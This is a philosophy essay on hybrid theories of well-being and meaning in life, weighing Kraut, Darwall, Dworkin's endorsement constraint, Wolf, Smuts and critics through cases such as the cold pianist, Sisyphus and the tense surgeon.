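Kraut's 1994 paper, *Desire and the Human Good*, gives three conditions for a good life. A person must love something, it must be worth loving, and she must stand in the right relation to it. Woodard takes "loving" to cover a range of attitudes, including desiring.

Another of Kraut's examples suggests why he doesn't think desire is enough. A man who has done something terrible decides to punish himself by giving up work he loves for a job he finds dull and pointless. He wants the dull job and gets it, but he doesn't *love* it. If satisfying a desire were enough to benefit him, his punishment would do him good to the extent that it worked.

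The third condition matters because a person can love something without having contact with it. A mother whom a court has separated from her children may love them as much as any mother does, and they are certainly worth loving, but she is still badly off. The right relation presumably varies with the object, since we live with the people we love but listen to music and climb mountains.

An account based on love also fits some cases more naturally than Raz's does. A man who lies on the sofa listening to Schubert isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense, and there is nothing for him to succeed at. But he loves the music, it is worth loving, and he is listening to it.

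Kraut later changed his mind about the role of desire. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), he starts from what it is for any living thing to flourish, including plants and animals, which have no projects. A human being flourishes by developing her physical, sensory, emotional, intellectual and social powers and enjoying their exercise. Wanting or choosing these things is not part of what makes them good for her. The cold pianist still falls short of flourishing, because she exercises her powers without enjoying it. But Kraut's view is now closer to perfectionism, and the attitude it still requires, enjoyment, is closer to the one Adams and Kagan require.

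### Darwall on appreciating worth

Darwall, in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), separates two questions that the other accounts tend to treat as one. The first is what it means for something to be good for a person. He answers that it is something we ought to want for her insofar as we care about her for her own sake. A severely depressed man may want nothing good for himself because he thinks he doesn't deserve it. His sister, who cares about him, wants him to eat, see his friends and get well. On Darwall's definition, her wishes are the better guide to what is good for him.

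The other question is what in fact benefits people most. Darwall's answer is activities, such as playing music, doing research or bringing up a child, in which a person appreciates the worth of something. The appreciation takes place in the activity itself. A violinist hears how a phrase ought to go and plays it that way, and a good teacher notices that a pupil is about to understand and waits.

We can test this answer with Darwall's definition. If you cared only about your newborn daughter, you would want her to have more than a long series of pleasant sensations, and more than prizes she didn't care about. You would probably hope that she finds some things that matter and can see why they matter. You would also want her to have warm baths and no toothache, which is why Darwall claims only that appreciating worth is the major source of well-being. This makes his view easier to believe than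 a strict joint-necessity view, but also less definite, because it doesn't settle how much well-being the grass counter gets from minor sources such as enjoyment when she lacks the major one.

The pianist is a harder case for Darwall than for Raz. She must hear how a phrase ought to go, or she couldn't play so well. If recognising excellence is enough for appreciation, then she appreciates the music and benefits from playing it. To reach the usual verdict that she doesn't benefit, we have to say that appreciating something involves being moved by it as well as judging it correctly.

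### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

Dworkin presented his account in his Tanner Lecture, "Foundations of Liberal Equality", and reprinted much of the material in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). The account has a political purpose. According to *How Liberal is Liberal Equality?*, a comment on the lecture, he wanted to make liberalism "continuous" with a view about how to live, rather than treat it only as a compromise between people who put their convictions aside to keep the peace.

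Dworkin divides well-being into two kinds. A person's volitional well-being improves when she gets what she wants. Her critical well-being improves when she has what she *should* want, meaning the things she would have a worse life for not caring about. Dworkin wants to sail well, but he doesn't think his life would be worse if he had never wanted to. He does think it would be worse if he didn't care about being close to his children. The endorsement constraint applies only to critical well-being.

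Dworkin then compares two models of what makes a life critically good. On the model of impact, a life is good because of its effects on the rest of the world, as Alexander Fleming's was because of penicillin. On the model of challenge, which Dworkin prefers, a person can live well or badly, and living well is valuable in itself, just as an elegant dive is good even though it has no lasting effect.

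If living well is a kind of performance, the performer's own view of what she is doing matters. We don't give a dancer credit for a graceful movement that was really a stumble. Dworkin therefore accepts the endorsement constraint: no component of a life can make it better for the person living it unless she endorses that component or, roughly, judges it to be good or appropriate in her life.

There is a weaker claim that is easy to confuse with it. Dworkin describes a misanthrope whom other people love, but who thinks their love is worthless. On the *additive* view, the love already makes his life better, and would make it better still if he came to value it. On the *constitutive* view, which is Dworkin's, the love does little or nothing for him until he values it. With made-up numbers, suppose that love which a person endorses is worth 10:

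| | The love without endorsement | The love with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Additive view | 7 | 10 |
| Constitutive view | 0 | 10 |

Only the constitutive view could support a general argument against forcing people to live better lives. If the additive view were true, a government could give the misanthrope 7 units of benefit against his will, and he would have no grounds to deny that it had helped him.

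### A man whom the law forces to pray

Dworkin does not object in principle to making people wear seat belts, because nearly everybody already wants to avoid injury. He calls this volitional paternalism. He objects to critical paternalism, which means coercing people in order to give them better lives than the ones they think good.

Suppose a law makes a convinced atheist go to church every morning, kneel and recite a prayer. Even if there is a God and a devout life is better than a secular one, the endorsement constraint implies that these mornings can't improve the man's life, because he doesn't endorse them. Critical paternalism is therefore self-defeating, and a liberal can oppose it without doubting that some lives are better than others.

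The example makes this elegant argument look stronger than it is. A man who mouths words he doesn't believe isn't really praying, so an objective theorist can agree that the mornings do him no good, because they lack whatever is valuable about prayer. To test the constraint itself, we need a case where coercion can produce the supposed good. If the government had made him study astronomy instead, he would have learned some astronomy, and people who think knowledge is good for us regardless of our attitudes would say that the lessons benefited him. Dworkin has to deny this, and the prayer example doesn't support his denial.

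The constraint also limits only what a government can *add* to a life. If gambling damages a gambler's life, a ban might make his life less bad even if he never endorses it. Dworkin replies, using the model of challenge, that deciding which ways of living to avoid is part of the challenge, so other people don't help us meet it by removing the bad options in advance. That may be right about a curriculum with every tempting book taken out, but it is less persuasive about a gambler who has already lost his house.

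There is also a political difficulty. Clayton (2013), in *Liberal Equality*, discusses Dworkin's later book *Justice for Hedgehogs*, which defends liberal politics on the basis of dignity as part of living well. Clayton raises the worry, associated with John Rawls, that basing political morality on a view about how to live threatens citizens' political autonomy. The same worry applies to the argument about prayer, because a believer who favours compulsory worship is unlikely to accept the model of challenge and could complain that the law now rests on somebody else's idea of a good life.

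### Endorsement that comes later

Augustine came to support the Roman laws against the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa, partly because people the laws had frightened into the Catholic Church later said they were grateful. If the man in our example comes to love his mornings in church, those mornings seem to pass Dworkin's test after all.

Dworkin accepts that later endorsement can sometimes count. His example is a child whose parents make him practise music. The child will probably come to agree that it made his life better, and if he doesn't, he has lost little, since he can live a life that makes no use of his training. So Dworkin allows short, limited coercion, provided the later endorsement is genuine and nobody has manipulated the person into it.

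The cold pianist shows how the example can go wrong. Her parents also made her practise, but she didn't go on to a life without music. By the time she could judge whether the piano suited her, she was earning her living from it. Dworkin could fairly say that her parents' coercion was neither short nor limited. But nobody could have known when she was six whether she would later endorse being made to practise, so his condition is more useful for judging the parents afterwards than for deciding what they should do at the time.

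In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, Wilkinson (2003) argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. For example, a novelist might be proud of her books until she is seventy, then join a strict religious order and condemn them as vanity. If only her last opinion counts, the books never benefited her, and a single miserable week at the end of a life could cancel everything good in it. If her opinion at the time counts instead, the books did benefit her, but the reluctant child gained nothing from his music lessons, however grateful he is now. If endorsement at any time is enough, the law benefited Augustine's converts.

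One might prefer the opinion she formed when her judgement was at its best. Wilkinson recalls Parfit's example of poets who become worse judges of their own poetry as they get older, and it would be odd to let the older poet overrule the younger. But we can't tell when a poet's judgement was at its best without knowing which of the poems are good. The worth of the poems then has a role that Dworkin had assigned to the poet's endorsement.

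### Mistakes, integrity and whole lives

People sometimes reject good things because they have their facts wrong. Suppose a biologist dies believing that her main discovery was an error, when in fact her work is sound and the error was in a rival's attempt to repeat her experiment. She doesn't endorse the discovery, so Dworkin seems committed to the implausible claim that it did nothing for her life. He could relax the constraint to require only the endorsement she would have given if she had known the facts. But the government that enforces prayer also thinks the atheist has his facts wrong, because he doesn't believe in God. Wilkinson concludes that, where people make important mistakes, Dworkin must choose between an implausible constraint and one that allows some of the paternalism he hoped to exclude.

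Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions. He thinks a person can't live better by going against her deepest convictions than by living at peace with them. Wilkinson replies that people ordinarily lose their integrity through what they themselves do. If the police march an atheist to church, he hasn't betrayed his beliefs, so he keeps his integrity.

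Integrity can even count in favour of coercion. Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids blood transfusions but who begs for one when his life is in danger. Dworkin thinks the man has a right to the transfusion, even though he is choosing against his own critical interests. If integrity were what mattered, it would be a reason to refuse him. A defender of Dworkin can answer, it seems correctly, that the right to choose protects people even when they choose badly. But then the objection to coercion rests on that right, which would protect the atheist just as well if the endorsement constraint were false.

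It is also unclear whether people have to endorse particular activities or their lives as a whole. Suppose a civil servant is content with his life but regards the brilliant comic verse he writes on trains as a silly habit. The verse can benefit him if he only has to endorse his life, but not if he has to endorse the verse itself. Requiring him to endorse only his life sounds better in this case. But the same requirement implies that a woman who thinks her life as a whole has been a mistake can't benefit from the one friendship she values in it, which seems harsh.

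The argument against paternalism also requires Dworkin to say that people must endorse the particular things in their lives. If endorsing one's life as a whole were enough, a government could force a man who was happy with his life overall to pray for an hour a week, and the constraint wouldn't rule out that the prayer had benefited him. Dworkin therefore has to accept the unwelcome result about the comic verse.

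### The surgeon who rarely enjoys her work

Imagine a surgeon who is sure her work is worth doing and would choose it again, but who rarely enjoys it. Operating makes her tense, the hours are long, and when an operation goes well she mostly feels relief.

A theory that requires enjoyment implies that her work as a surgeon benefits her little. Adams could say it benefits her more if she savours her career after retiring, but she may never do so. A theory that requires desire counts her work as a benefit, since she wants to do it. But her desire is stronger after a holiday than on a wet Monday, and it would be strange if the benefit she gets from surgery varied in the same way.

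Raz considers the surgeon very well off, as long as she succeeds. If a patient dies despite excellent surgery, she has failed at one goal, but not at the larger goal of being a good surgeon. Dworkin can reach a similar conclusion more directly, because the operation was a skilful response to a difficult challenge whether or not the patient lived. For Darwall, whether she benefits depends on whether she still appreciates the worth of her work while she does it, and her tension may be a sign that she does. Kraut's 1994 criterion was whether she loves surgery, and many people love things they seldom enjoy. By 2007 he had made enjoyment part of flourishing, which made it harder for him to count her as well off.

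Two of her colleagues are equally skilled. One loves operating but believes, wrongly, that it is a trivial way to spend a life. The other believes that surgery is worthwhile and the right career for her, but she stopped caring about it years ago and wishes every morning that she could stay at home.

| | Enjoys it | Wants to do it | Endorses it | Pursues it wholeheartedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tense surgeon | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
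| The one who thinks it trivial | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| The one who has stopped caring | No | No | Yes | No |

If endorsement is necessary, the surgeon who thinks her work is trivial doesn't benefit from it, even though she loves it and it saves lives. That is hard to accept. The surgeon who has stopped caring shows that a hybrid theory must require more than a favourable judgement, though she isn't a counterexample to Dworkin's constraint, which only makes endorsement necessary. She approves of her work as people approve of paying their taxes, and she seems hardly better off than the pianist. The tense surgeon also gets little pleasure, but she cares a great deal whether the stitches hold.

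## Wolf on meaning in life

The tense surgeon cares whether the stitches hold for the patient's sake, not because of anything that operating does for her. She needn't be acting out of duty either, since nobody would blame her for moving to an easier job. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that philosophers overlook such motives because they tend to sort all reasons into self-interest and morality. When Wolf stays up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume, she does it out of love, not because she thinks the lost sleep is good for her or that she has a moral duty to make the wings stand out at a good angle. She thinks a cellist who practises for the sake of the music has the same kind of reason, and that being open to these "reasons of love" is central to our ability to live meaningful lives.

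Love alone isn't enough for meaning, because people can love things that don't deserve it. Wolf's best-known formula is that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". *Meaningfulness and kinds of normative reasons* (2012) traces the phrase to her 1997 article *Happiness and Meaning*. Wolf summarizes that article in an encyclopedia entry, *Life, meaning of*, saying that meaning comes from active and fulfilling engagement in projects of objective worth. In her 2010 book, based on two lectures she gave at Princeton in 2007, she says that meaning comes from loving things worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. She notes that her older talk of "projects" conveys the element of love less well.

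To be actively engaged with something valuable, a person must have a positive attitude towards it and also create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise affirm it. Someone who cares about a rainforest but never does anything about it has only the attitude. Being busy isn't enough either. Lecture notes on Wolf from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of an alienated housewife whose days are full of activity but whose heart isn't in it.

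It is less clear whether a man adds meaning to his life by lying on his sofa listening to Schubert. He loves the music, and it is worth loving. But Wolf thinks that a walk in the woods or a fine chocolate is good only for the person who enjoys it, and she might say the same about his listening. If so, it adds little or no meaning to his life.

### One good among others

Wolf's theory is about meaning, which she treats as one ingredient of a good life alongside others such as happiness. An activity adds meaning to a person's life only if it is objectively valuable and the person cares about it, but a harmless activity that is merely fun can still be worth doing. Someone who enjoys counting blades of grass can benefit from the pleasure even though the counting gives her life no meaning. Wolf's view of a good life as a whole is therefore closer to a pluralist view than to a joint-necessity view,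 on which nothing benefits a person unless it meets both conditions. She says less about whether something valuable can benefit a person who doesn't care about it, though she remarks that its contribution to the quality of that person's life is limited at best.

Meaning and happiness can conflict. A woman who adopts a child with severe disabilities may have a more meaningful life than she would otherwise have had, but a harder and more anxious one. Wolf thinks there may be no answer to which life is better for her. The woman may not care which is better for her, because she loves the child. Wolf also doesn't think that we should try to make our lives as meaningful as possible.

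Philosophy Now's *The Good Life Paradox* raises the worry that "meaning" might just be another name for whatever parts of well-being have nothing to do with pleasure. This doesn't quite fit Wolf's theory, because an objective theorist could count the cold pianist's achievement as one of those parts, whereas Wolf would deny that it gives her life much meaning. But the worry shows that someone could accept most of what Wolf says about meaning and treat it as a partial theory of well-being. That is how Wolf's account bears on the dispute between hybrid theories and their rivals.

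### The goldfish, the housewife and the stone

Wolf gives several examples of people who are contented but spend their time on things of little value. One loves smoking pot all day, another lives for her pet goldfish, and a third copies out *War and Peace* by hand. They may enjoy their lives, but Wolf doubts that those lives are meaningful.

The opposite case is a person who, like the cold pianist, does valuable work and gets nothing from it. Besides the housewife, Wolf mentions conscripted soldiers and assembly-line workers. They may know that their work is valuable, but if they can't identify with it or take pride in it, they can reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning.

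Some of these people may be acting only to avoid something worse. *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* argues that acting from attraction adds to a good life in a way that acting from aversion does not. A soldier who digs a trench for fear of punishment is clearly acting from aversion. The tense surgeon is harder to classify, because she may be drawn by the thought of the patient recovering or driven by dread of a mistake, and she may be unable to say which.

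Wolf knows that people are uncomfortable judging lives like the goldfish lover's, so she turns to the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it rolls back down every time. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones above all else. Taylor thinks Sisyphus now has an excellent life. Wolf points out that his work is as futile as before and something desirable still seems to be missing.

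Wolf suspects that the injection that makes Sisyphus love rolling stones has made him worse off in one respect. She can think of only two ways it could make stone-rolling fulfilling. Either it makes him see something in the task that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so much that he no longer notices how pointless the task is. A hedonist will disagree that he is worse off, because the only change that matters to a hedonist is the one from misery to delight. Wolf accepts that people may differ over whether the happy or the unhappy Sisyphus is better off overall, but thinks they can agree that it would be better not to be Sisyphus at all.

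Her two explanations leave out a Sisyphus who is as clear-headed as the grass counter, knows the stone will achieve nothing, and loves rolling it anyway. Wolf would probably say that he isn't fulfilled. She thinks finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as good independently of oneself, which is why we wouldn't naturally call eating a perfectly ripe peach fulfilling. The clear-headed Sisyphus sees no such good in rolling his stone, so on her view he gets only intense pleasure from it. This answer is consistent, but it settles his case by definition, and anyone who agrees with Taylor can reply that fulfilment, defined this way, isn't so important.

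Wolf also uses Sisyphus to show why the two conditions have to be connected. Suppose that Sisyphus's stone, unknown to him, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village. He loves rolling the stone, and doing so is useful, but he doesn't care about the village, and Wolf can't see why scaring off the vultures should make his life any more meaningful. The same is true of a pot-smoker whose smoke happens to ease a sick neighbour's pain. Kagan's requirement that the pleasure be *in* the good thing has a similar purpose.

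### Why worth should matter to someone who already feels fulfilled

A deluded Sisyphus is in much the same position as Raz's gambler, who would stop taking pride in gambling if he discovered his mistake. Wolf explains why people care about not being mistaken in this way. We can look at our own lives from outside, and we want to think well of ourselves, so we naturally hope that our lives would look worthwhile from there too. She also connects this hope with our wish not to be alone. An artist whom everybody scorns may keep going because she believes that her work is good and that others may see this one day.

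Such people want their lives to *be* a certain way. A lonely man who wants company doesn't get it by coming to feel, wrongly, that he has friends. Similarly, a woman who wants to do something worthwhile doesn't satisfy that wish just by feeling that she is.

Wolf describes these interests as pervasive but perhaps not universal, and rejects the suggestion that only comfortable or unusually reflective people have them. Someone struggling to find food may not have time to think about whether her life is worthwhile, but the question might still matter to her. The argument is weaker for people who don't have these interests at all. Wolf can still say that their lives lack meaning, but she can't explain why this is bad by pointing to something they want and don't have.

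In *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, Thomas instead objects that Wolf may have explained why people want to take part in projects that happen to be meaningful, but not why they want meaning itself. A person could want the library to stay open, and campaign for it, without any desire for a meaningful life.

Nomy Arpaly, one of the four commentators in the 2010 volume, is also suspicious of meaning as a motive. She says that a man who helps his wife because loving her gives meaning to his life has had, in Bernard Williams's phrase, one thought too many. He should help her because she needs help. Wolf agrees, and admits that her lectures were unclear about this. She contrasts reasons of love with reasons of pleasure. If you buy a pizza for pleasure and then realise that it won't be good for you overall, you have a reason to reconsider. But if you are about to visit your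 brother in hospital and conclude that the visit won't make your life more meaningful, that is irrelevant to whether you should go.

Wolf thinks that considerations of meaning are more useful when we think about other people. Parents may pay for music lessons partly because they hope their child will find something to be passionate about. Here the theory fits well with Darwall's test of what we ought to want for someone we care about. The example also partly answers Thomas, because the parents seem to want meaning for their child, not only the survival of the violin repertoire.

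### Stauffenberg and the need for fulfilment

Robert Adams, who also commented on the lectures, largely agrees with Wolf but doubts that a meaningful life has to involve feelings of fulfilment. His example is Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to assassinate Hitler and lead a coup on 20 July 1944. The plot failed and led to hundreds of deaths, including his own. Someone who spoke to him late that evening thought he looked indescribably sad.

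Adams thinks it practically certain that Stauffenberg still found his life meaningful. But if he had been so disappointed that he thought it had all been meaningless, Adams finds it very implausible that he would have been right. Perhaps love is enough to make a life meaningful, if it gives a person purposes that make sense to him and he acts on them. Stauffenberg may have found some consolation in having done what he could, but consolation is not fulfilment, and it needn't feel good on the whole.

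Adams's objection is compatible with his own definition of well-being as a life of enjoying the excellent, because Stauffenberg's last months could have been extremely meaningful without being good for him. But if meaning is part of well-being, as Wolf thinks, then dropping the fulfilment requirement commits us to accepting that something can make a person's life go better in one respect even when he gets no joy from it.

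In her response, Wolf concedes that "fulfilment" was a misleading word, because it suggests success and contentment, whereas writing a book or raising a child involves long stretches of boredom and frustration. She now thinks that a range of attitudes can satisfy the subjective condition, including love, excitement and absorption. But she doesn't think love is enough by itself. The alienated housewife may love her family and the conscript his country, yet both can feel trapped and empty.

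Stauffenberg and the housewife both act out of love, and neither has to feel fulfilled, so it isn't obvious why only his life is a model of meaning. One explanation is that he was wholeheartedly committed to the plot itself, whereas she loves her family but not the housework. If that is right, what matters is whether a person's love extends to what she does all day. This condition is close to Raz's requirement that we pursue our goals wholeheartedly, and it doesn't require the pursuit to feel good.

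The example also raises the question of whether a meaningful life requires success. Wolf had earlier described a meaningful life as one that is "at least somewhat successfully engaged" in valuable projects, as quoted in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. The notes call a life that fails this test "Bankrupt". A scientist whose rival reaches the discovery just before her may feel that her years of work have been wasted. Wolf replies that this is usually too harsh. The scientist has contributed to a shared enterprise and probably taught her students well, and she can see these things as part of what she was trying to do. Stauffenberg, too, achieved at least one of his aims, to show the world that some Germans had stood up to Hitler.

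### Smuts on doing good without caring

Aaron Smuts went further than Adams in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life* (2013) and dropped the subjective condition. On his account, a person's life is meaningful to the extent that she is causally responsible for good. She needn't have intended the good or even know about it, and it doesn't matter whether the same good would have come about without her.

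This seems right about some people. In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, George Bailey spends his life running a small savings business in a town he longs to leave, and comes to think he is worth more dead than alive. An angel then shows him how much worse off everybody would have been without him. His life seems to have been meaningful all along, though he hadn't noticed. But George does care about his family and his neighbours, so his case doesn't settle whether a life can be meaningful without such caring. The Sisyphus case removes the caring, and there Smuts has to say that scaring off the vultures gives Sisyphus's life some meaning, which is much harder to believe.

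Smuts separates meaningfulness from how fulfilled a person feels, which is an acceptable use of the word. The cold pianist has given thousands of people pleasure, so her life has plenty of meaning in Smuts's sense. But it doesn't follow that any of this was good for *her*, so a hybrid theorist can accept his account of meaning without giving up any of their claims about well-being.

### Whether worth is needed

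Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, another commentator, would rather drop the other condition, objective value. They agree that something is wrong with a life devoted to a goldfish, but they don't think we need objective value to explain what it is.

Arpaly's explanation is that no normal adult could be fulfilled by a goldfish. If a woman claims to be, we suspect that she is wrong about the facts, perhaps because she thinks the fish understands her, or that she is depressed and has forgotten what fulfilment is like. She isn't learning anything, using much of her mind or spending time with people who appreciate her. By contrast, Arpaly describes a child with an intellectual disability who lives in an institution and learns, with great effort, to look after a goldfish. The staff admire the fish, and the child is proud of his new skill. Looking after the fish gives his life meaning,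 because it meets needs that it couldn't meet for the woman.

Haidt appeals to "vital engagement", an idea he takes from the psychologists Jeanne Nakamura and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. It combines *flow*, enjoyable absorption in a challenging activity, with a sense that the activity matters. His example is a student of his who took riding lessons as a child, went on to study the history of horses, chose her university for its riding team, and made most of her close friends through riding. Haidt thinks she had found meaning, and that hardly anyone builds a life like this around racing lawnmowers or sitting on flagpoles.

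These are good explanations of why we rarely meet anyone like the fulfilled goldfish lover. But Wolf notices that they make fulfilment itself more objective. If fulfilment means actually having friends and using one's abilities, a person can be wrong about whether she has it. Wolf also asks why developing one's natural capacities should make a life meaningful, whatever those capacities are.

The example of a cult tests the disagreement between Wolf and Haidt better than the goldfish example does. A recruit might find the chanting absorbing, study the founder's writings for years, and make all her friends among the members. She would then have everything that riding gave Haidt's student, so Haidt would find it hard to deny that she has found meaning. Wolf can say that she is mistaken, because the leader doesn't deserve her devotion.

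However, Wolf's response to Haidt and Arpaly makes this less certain. She accepts that worth can grow out of interest. At first, there was presumably nothing valuable about throwing a ball through a hoop while others tried to stop you. But players developed skills, made friends and started teams, and now basketball offers many people something worth caring about. Wolf thinks that even lawnmower racing could acquire some value this way. A cult also produces skills and friendships, so she needs to explain why these don't make devotion to its leader worthwhile. She could say that they are good things about life in the cult but don't make the leader more worthy of devotion. That seems correct, but then worth can't come entirely from what people build around the things they love.

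### Who decides what is worthwhile

Wolf offers no theory of objective value, and she calls the lack of a good one an unsolved problem in philosophy. She suggests that activities are more likely to give meaning if they are useful or challenging, and that their value should be roughly proportional to the time people spend on them. For example, making another handwritten copy of *War and Peace* may have some value, but hardly enough to justify spending years on it.

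Wolf rejects the idea that a thing is valuable just because someone thinks so. A group's opinion doesn't make it valuable either, since a group can be wrong about value just as one person can. She also sees a problem with appealing to what a perfectly informed and sensitive judge would value. If the judge's approval makes a thing valuable, it is puzzling that an imaginary person's approval should count for more than a real one's. If the judge approves of things because they are already valuable, we still don't know what makes them valuable.

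Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that counterexamples to subjectivism don't justify a requirement of objective value. One could hold, for instance, that we call Sisyphus's life meaningless by the standard of our own values, which have no further authority over him. Wolf claims less than the word "objective" suggests. She says only that people can be mistaken about what is valuable, not that values exist independently of human needs. But her position still requires that Sisyphus is mistaken about what is valuable, and doesn't merely have different values from ours.

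Critics may suspect that such judgements are elitist. Wolf admits that her examples reflect "bourgeois American values", and Haidt thinks they are narrower still because they are also politically liberal. He worries that if someone found an adequate theory of objective value, Wolf might have to tell his student that her love of horses was meaningless.

Wolf thinks nobody in particular has the authority to say what is worthwhile. Philosophers have no special expertise in this, and everyone does better by comparing experiences and treating their conclusions as tentative. She imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking that he was wasting his time with his guitar. If his mother did think so, she was wrong, and we can say this only if there was something to be wrong about. Wolf also thinks that riders are well placed to explain what is valuable about riding, and that it would do the student no harm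 to ask herself what that is.

This is a good answer to the charge that Wolf wants experts to grade other people's lives. It is less reassuring for people with unusual passions, because she is inclined to think that almost anything is valuable if enough people have cared about it for long enough. Riding passes this test easily, but a person who works alone on something strange can't appeal to a tradition. John Koethe, a poet and philosopher who also commented on the lectures, discusses Henry Darger, a reclusive Chicago janitor. After Darger's death in 1973, people discovered that he had written an illustrated story of more than fifteen thousand pages. Koethe finds the pictures powerful, but thinks it is probably indeterminate whether they fulfil an artistic commitment or result from a disturbing compulsion. A neighbour who saw Darger at work in the 1950s might well have thought his project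 no more worthwhile than copying out *War and Peace*.

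## The case against requiring both enjoyment and worth

Suppose Darger loved every hour he spent on his story, but the story was worthless. On a joint-necessity view, those decades of enjoyment did him no good. Pluralists find this hard to believe. They also think that forty years of superb playing benefited the cold pianist, even though she never cared about it. If they are right about either case, a benefit doesn't always need both engagement and worth.

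### A drink before bed

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Brad Hooker imagines a man called Ajay who has had some success, no matter how much, in worthwhile goals. Someone introduces him to a drink that he can savour every night before bed, and nothing else in his life changes. Hooker thinks Ajay is now a little better off.

Ajay is a better test than the grass counter because he gives nothing up. He pursues the same goals as before and has his drink as well. When we imagine a brilliant mathematician counting blades of grass, we can hardly help thinking about the theorems she isn't proving, so we may be judging the waste rather than her pleasure.

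Raz anticipated this objection. He accepts that stretching out in the sun or noticing a pretty rose gives him real pleasure, but he doesn't think the pleasure makes his life any better. The pleasure of seeing the rose would if he were a flower lover, because it would then contribute a tiny bit to one of his goals. Hooker agrees that this pleasure benefits the flower lover more, but he doesn't see why it shouldn't benefit other people at all. Raz's reply will satisfy people who already think that well-being is a kind of success, since Ajay is no more successful than he was. Other people can accept everything Raz says about success and still think that Ajay has gained something.

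Hooker also suggests, as a compromise, that perhaps no quantity of passive pleasure would be worth a significant amount of friendship or achievement. Raz could then keep ranking active pleasures above passive ones without saying that passive pleasures add nothing to well-being.

Delaney (2018), in *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being*, turns examples like Ajay's into a general objection. He calls a pleasure harmless when it is neither pleasure in something bad nor linked to an objective good. Most of us think that such pleasures make a life go better, but a theory on which well-being is pleasure in objective goods seems to imply that they don't. Delaney argues that hybrid theorists have no obvious way to answer this objection.

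A defender of the requirement could deny that there are many such pleasures. Adams holds that nearly all enjoyment is enjoyment of something excellent, the main exceptions being malicious and vain pleasures. A well-made drink might be excellent in a small way, in which case Ajay's evenings would count as worthwhile. But by that standard the grass counter's activity may count too, since she could be enjoying the green of the lawn or the satisfaction of a careful count. Adams could plausibly reply that she enjoys only a slight excellence and so benefits only slightly, but a pluralist would say roughly the same about her.

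Kagan has suggested that sensory pleasure might count as enjoyment of one's own body, which is itself a good thing to have. This fits his requirement that the pleasure be *in* the good, but only if we accept a strange description of what Ajay is doing, since Ajay would probably say he was enjoying the drink, not his palate. Hooker's other version of the case, in which Ajay starts to have especially pleasant dreams, is even harder to describe as enjoyment of a body.

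A hybrid theorist might instead say that physical pleasures benefit us because they are part of being healthy. Delaney doubts this. According to some prominent theories of health, disease requires a biological dysfunction, meaning that some part of the body fails to function properly. To show that the pleasure of a massage promotes health, we would have to connect it with some biological function, and it is hard to see which one. Even if there is one, it would be odd if we had to find it before we could say that the massage is good for us.

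### Achievement without joy

In *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, Sarch (2012) criticises theories that start from a subjective good and adjust its value according to the worth of its object. He prefers theories on which well-being has several separate components. As Hurka reports, Sarch asks us to imagine someone who can't feel pleasure or pain but who achieves many remarkable goals. Surely this life is better than one the same person spends watching paint dry.

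The example is a problem for Adams and Kagan, who require enjoyment, but less of a problem for Raz, because the achiever has goals and succeeds in them. If a person who feels no pleasure can still be wholehearted, he may be very well off by Raz's standard. To challenge every kind of hybrid theory, one example would have to involve someone who does something excellent and isn't engaged with it in any way.

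Hurka imagines that Picasso paints, and Tiger Woods plays golf, only to make money. Either man would count blades of grass instead if that paid more, and if somebody gave him the money, he would stop working and eat chocolate. Hurka thinks their lives are still considerably better than if they had earned the same amount, from the same motive, by counting grass. He doesn't deny that something is missing, but he finds it "too high-minded" to say that the painting and the golf have little or no value unless the men care about them for their own sakes.

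This example resembles the cold pianist, except that Hurka gives both men lives full of pleasure. He does this because when we imagine someone who doesn't enjoy her work, we may picture her whole life as joyless, and our reaction to that can affect how we judge the work. Both men enjoy food and love. Woods even enjoys being on the course, because he likes strolling down green fairways in the sunshine, but he would like it just as much if he were there to count blades of grass. He takes no pleasure in the golf itself. On a joint-necessity view, this happy man's life is no better than if he had spent it on something trivial instead of great golf.

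This makes the usual verdict on the pianist less secure. If she also has a happy marriage and a garden she loves, it is harder to feel sorry for her and harder to be confident that her playing adds nothing to her life. It still isn't obvious that the playing benefits her. When Hurka says that Woods's life is better with the golf, he may be responding to how impressive the life is, which wouldn't show that the golf benefits Woods.

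Kagan can make this reply systematically because he distinguishes how good a person's life is from how well off she is. He allows that knowledge she doesn't enjoy can improve her life, but not that it makes her better off. He could also agree with Sarch that the achiever's life is better than the paint-watcher's, and with Hurka about Woods, while denying that the achiever or Woods gains any well-being from what he does.

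This reply is useful only if we can tell the two kinds of judgement apart. Darwall's test can help, since it asks what we would want for someone insofar as we cared about him for his own sake. Steven Wall and David Sobel, who reject joint necessity, use a case that fits this test well. Parents are going to make their child do something that she doesn't love and never will. They can choose an activity that develops her talents or one that is completely pointless. Wall and Sobel think the worthwhile activity is better for her. Most parents would choose it, but they would normally hope that she would come to like it or find some use for it later. If we remove both hopes, as the case requires, I suspect many people would still choose the worthwhile activity but would be less sure that they were choosing it for the child's sake.

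A hybrid theorist can also deny that unenjoyed achievements benefit anyone. Woodard points out that hedonists deny this too, and that we don't usually think such cases refute hedonism. But he sees why the denial might look less stable coming from a hybrid theorist. Hedonists say that achievements are never part of well-being, while hybrid theorists say that they are when the person enjoys them. Hurka adds that hybrid theorists already accept one objective good, the combination of worth and engagement, so they can't object to objective goods in general. They can still object to counting unenjoyed achievement as a good, on the ground that the person doesn't enjoy it.

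### Resented and unwanted goods

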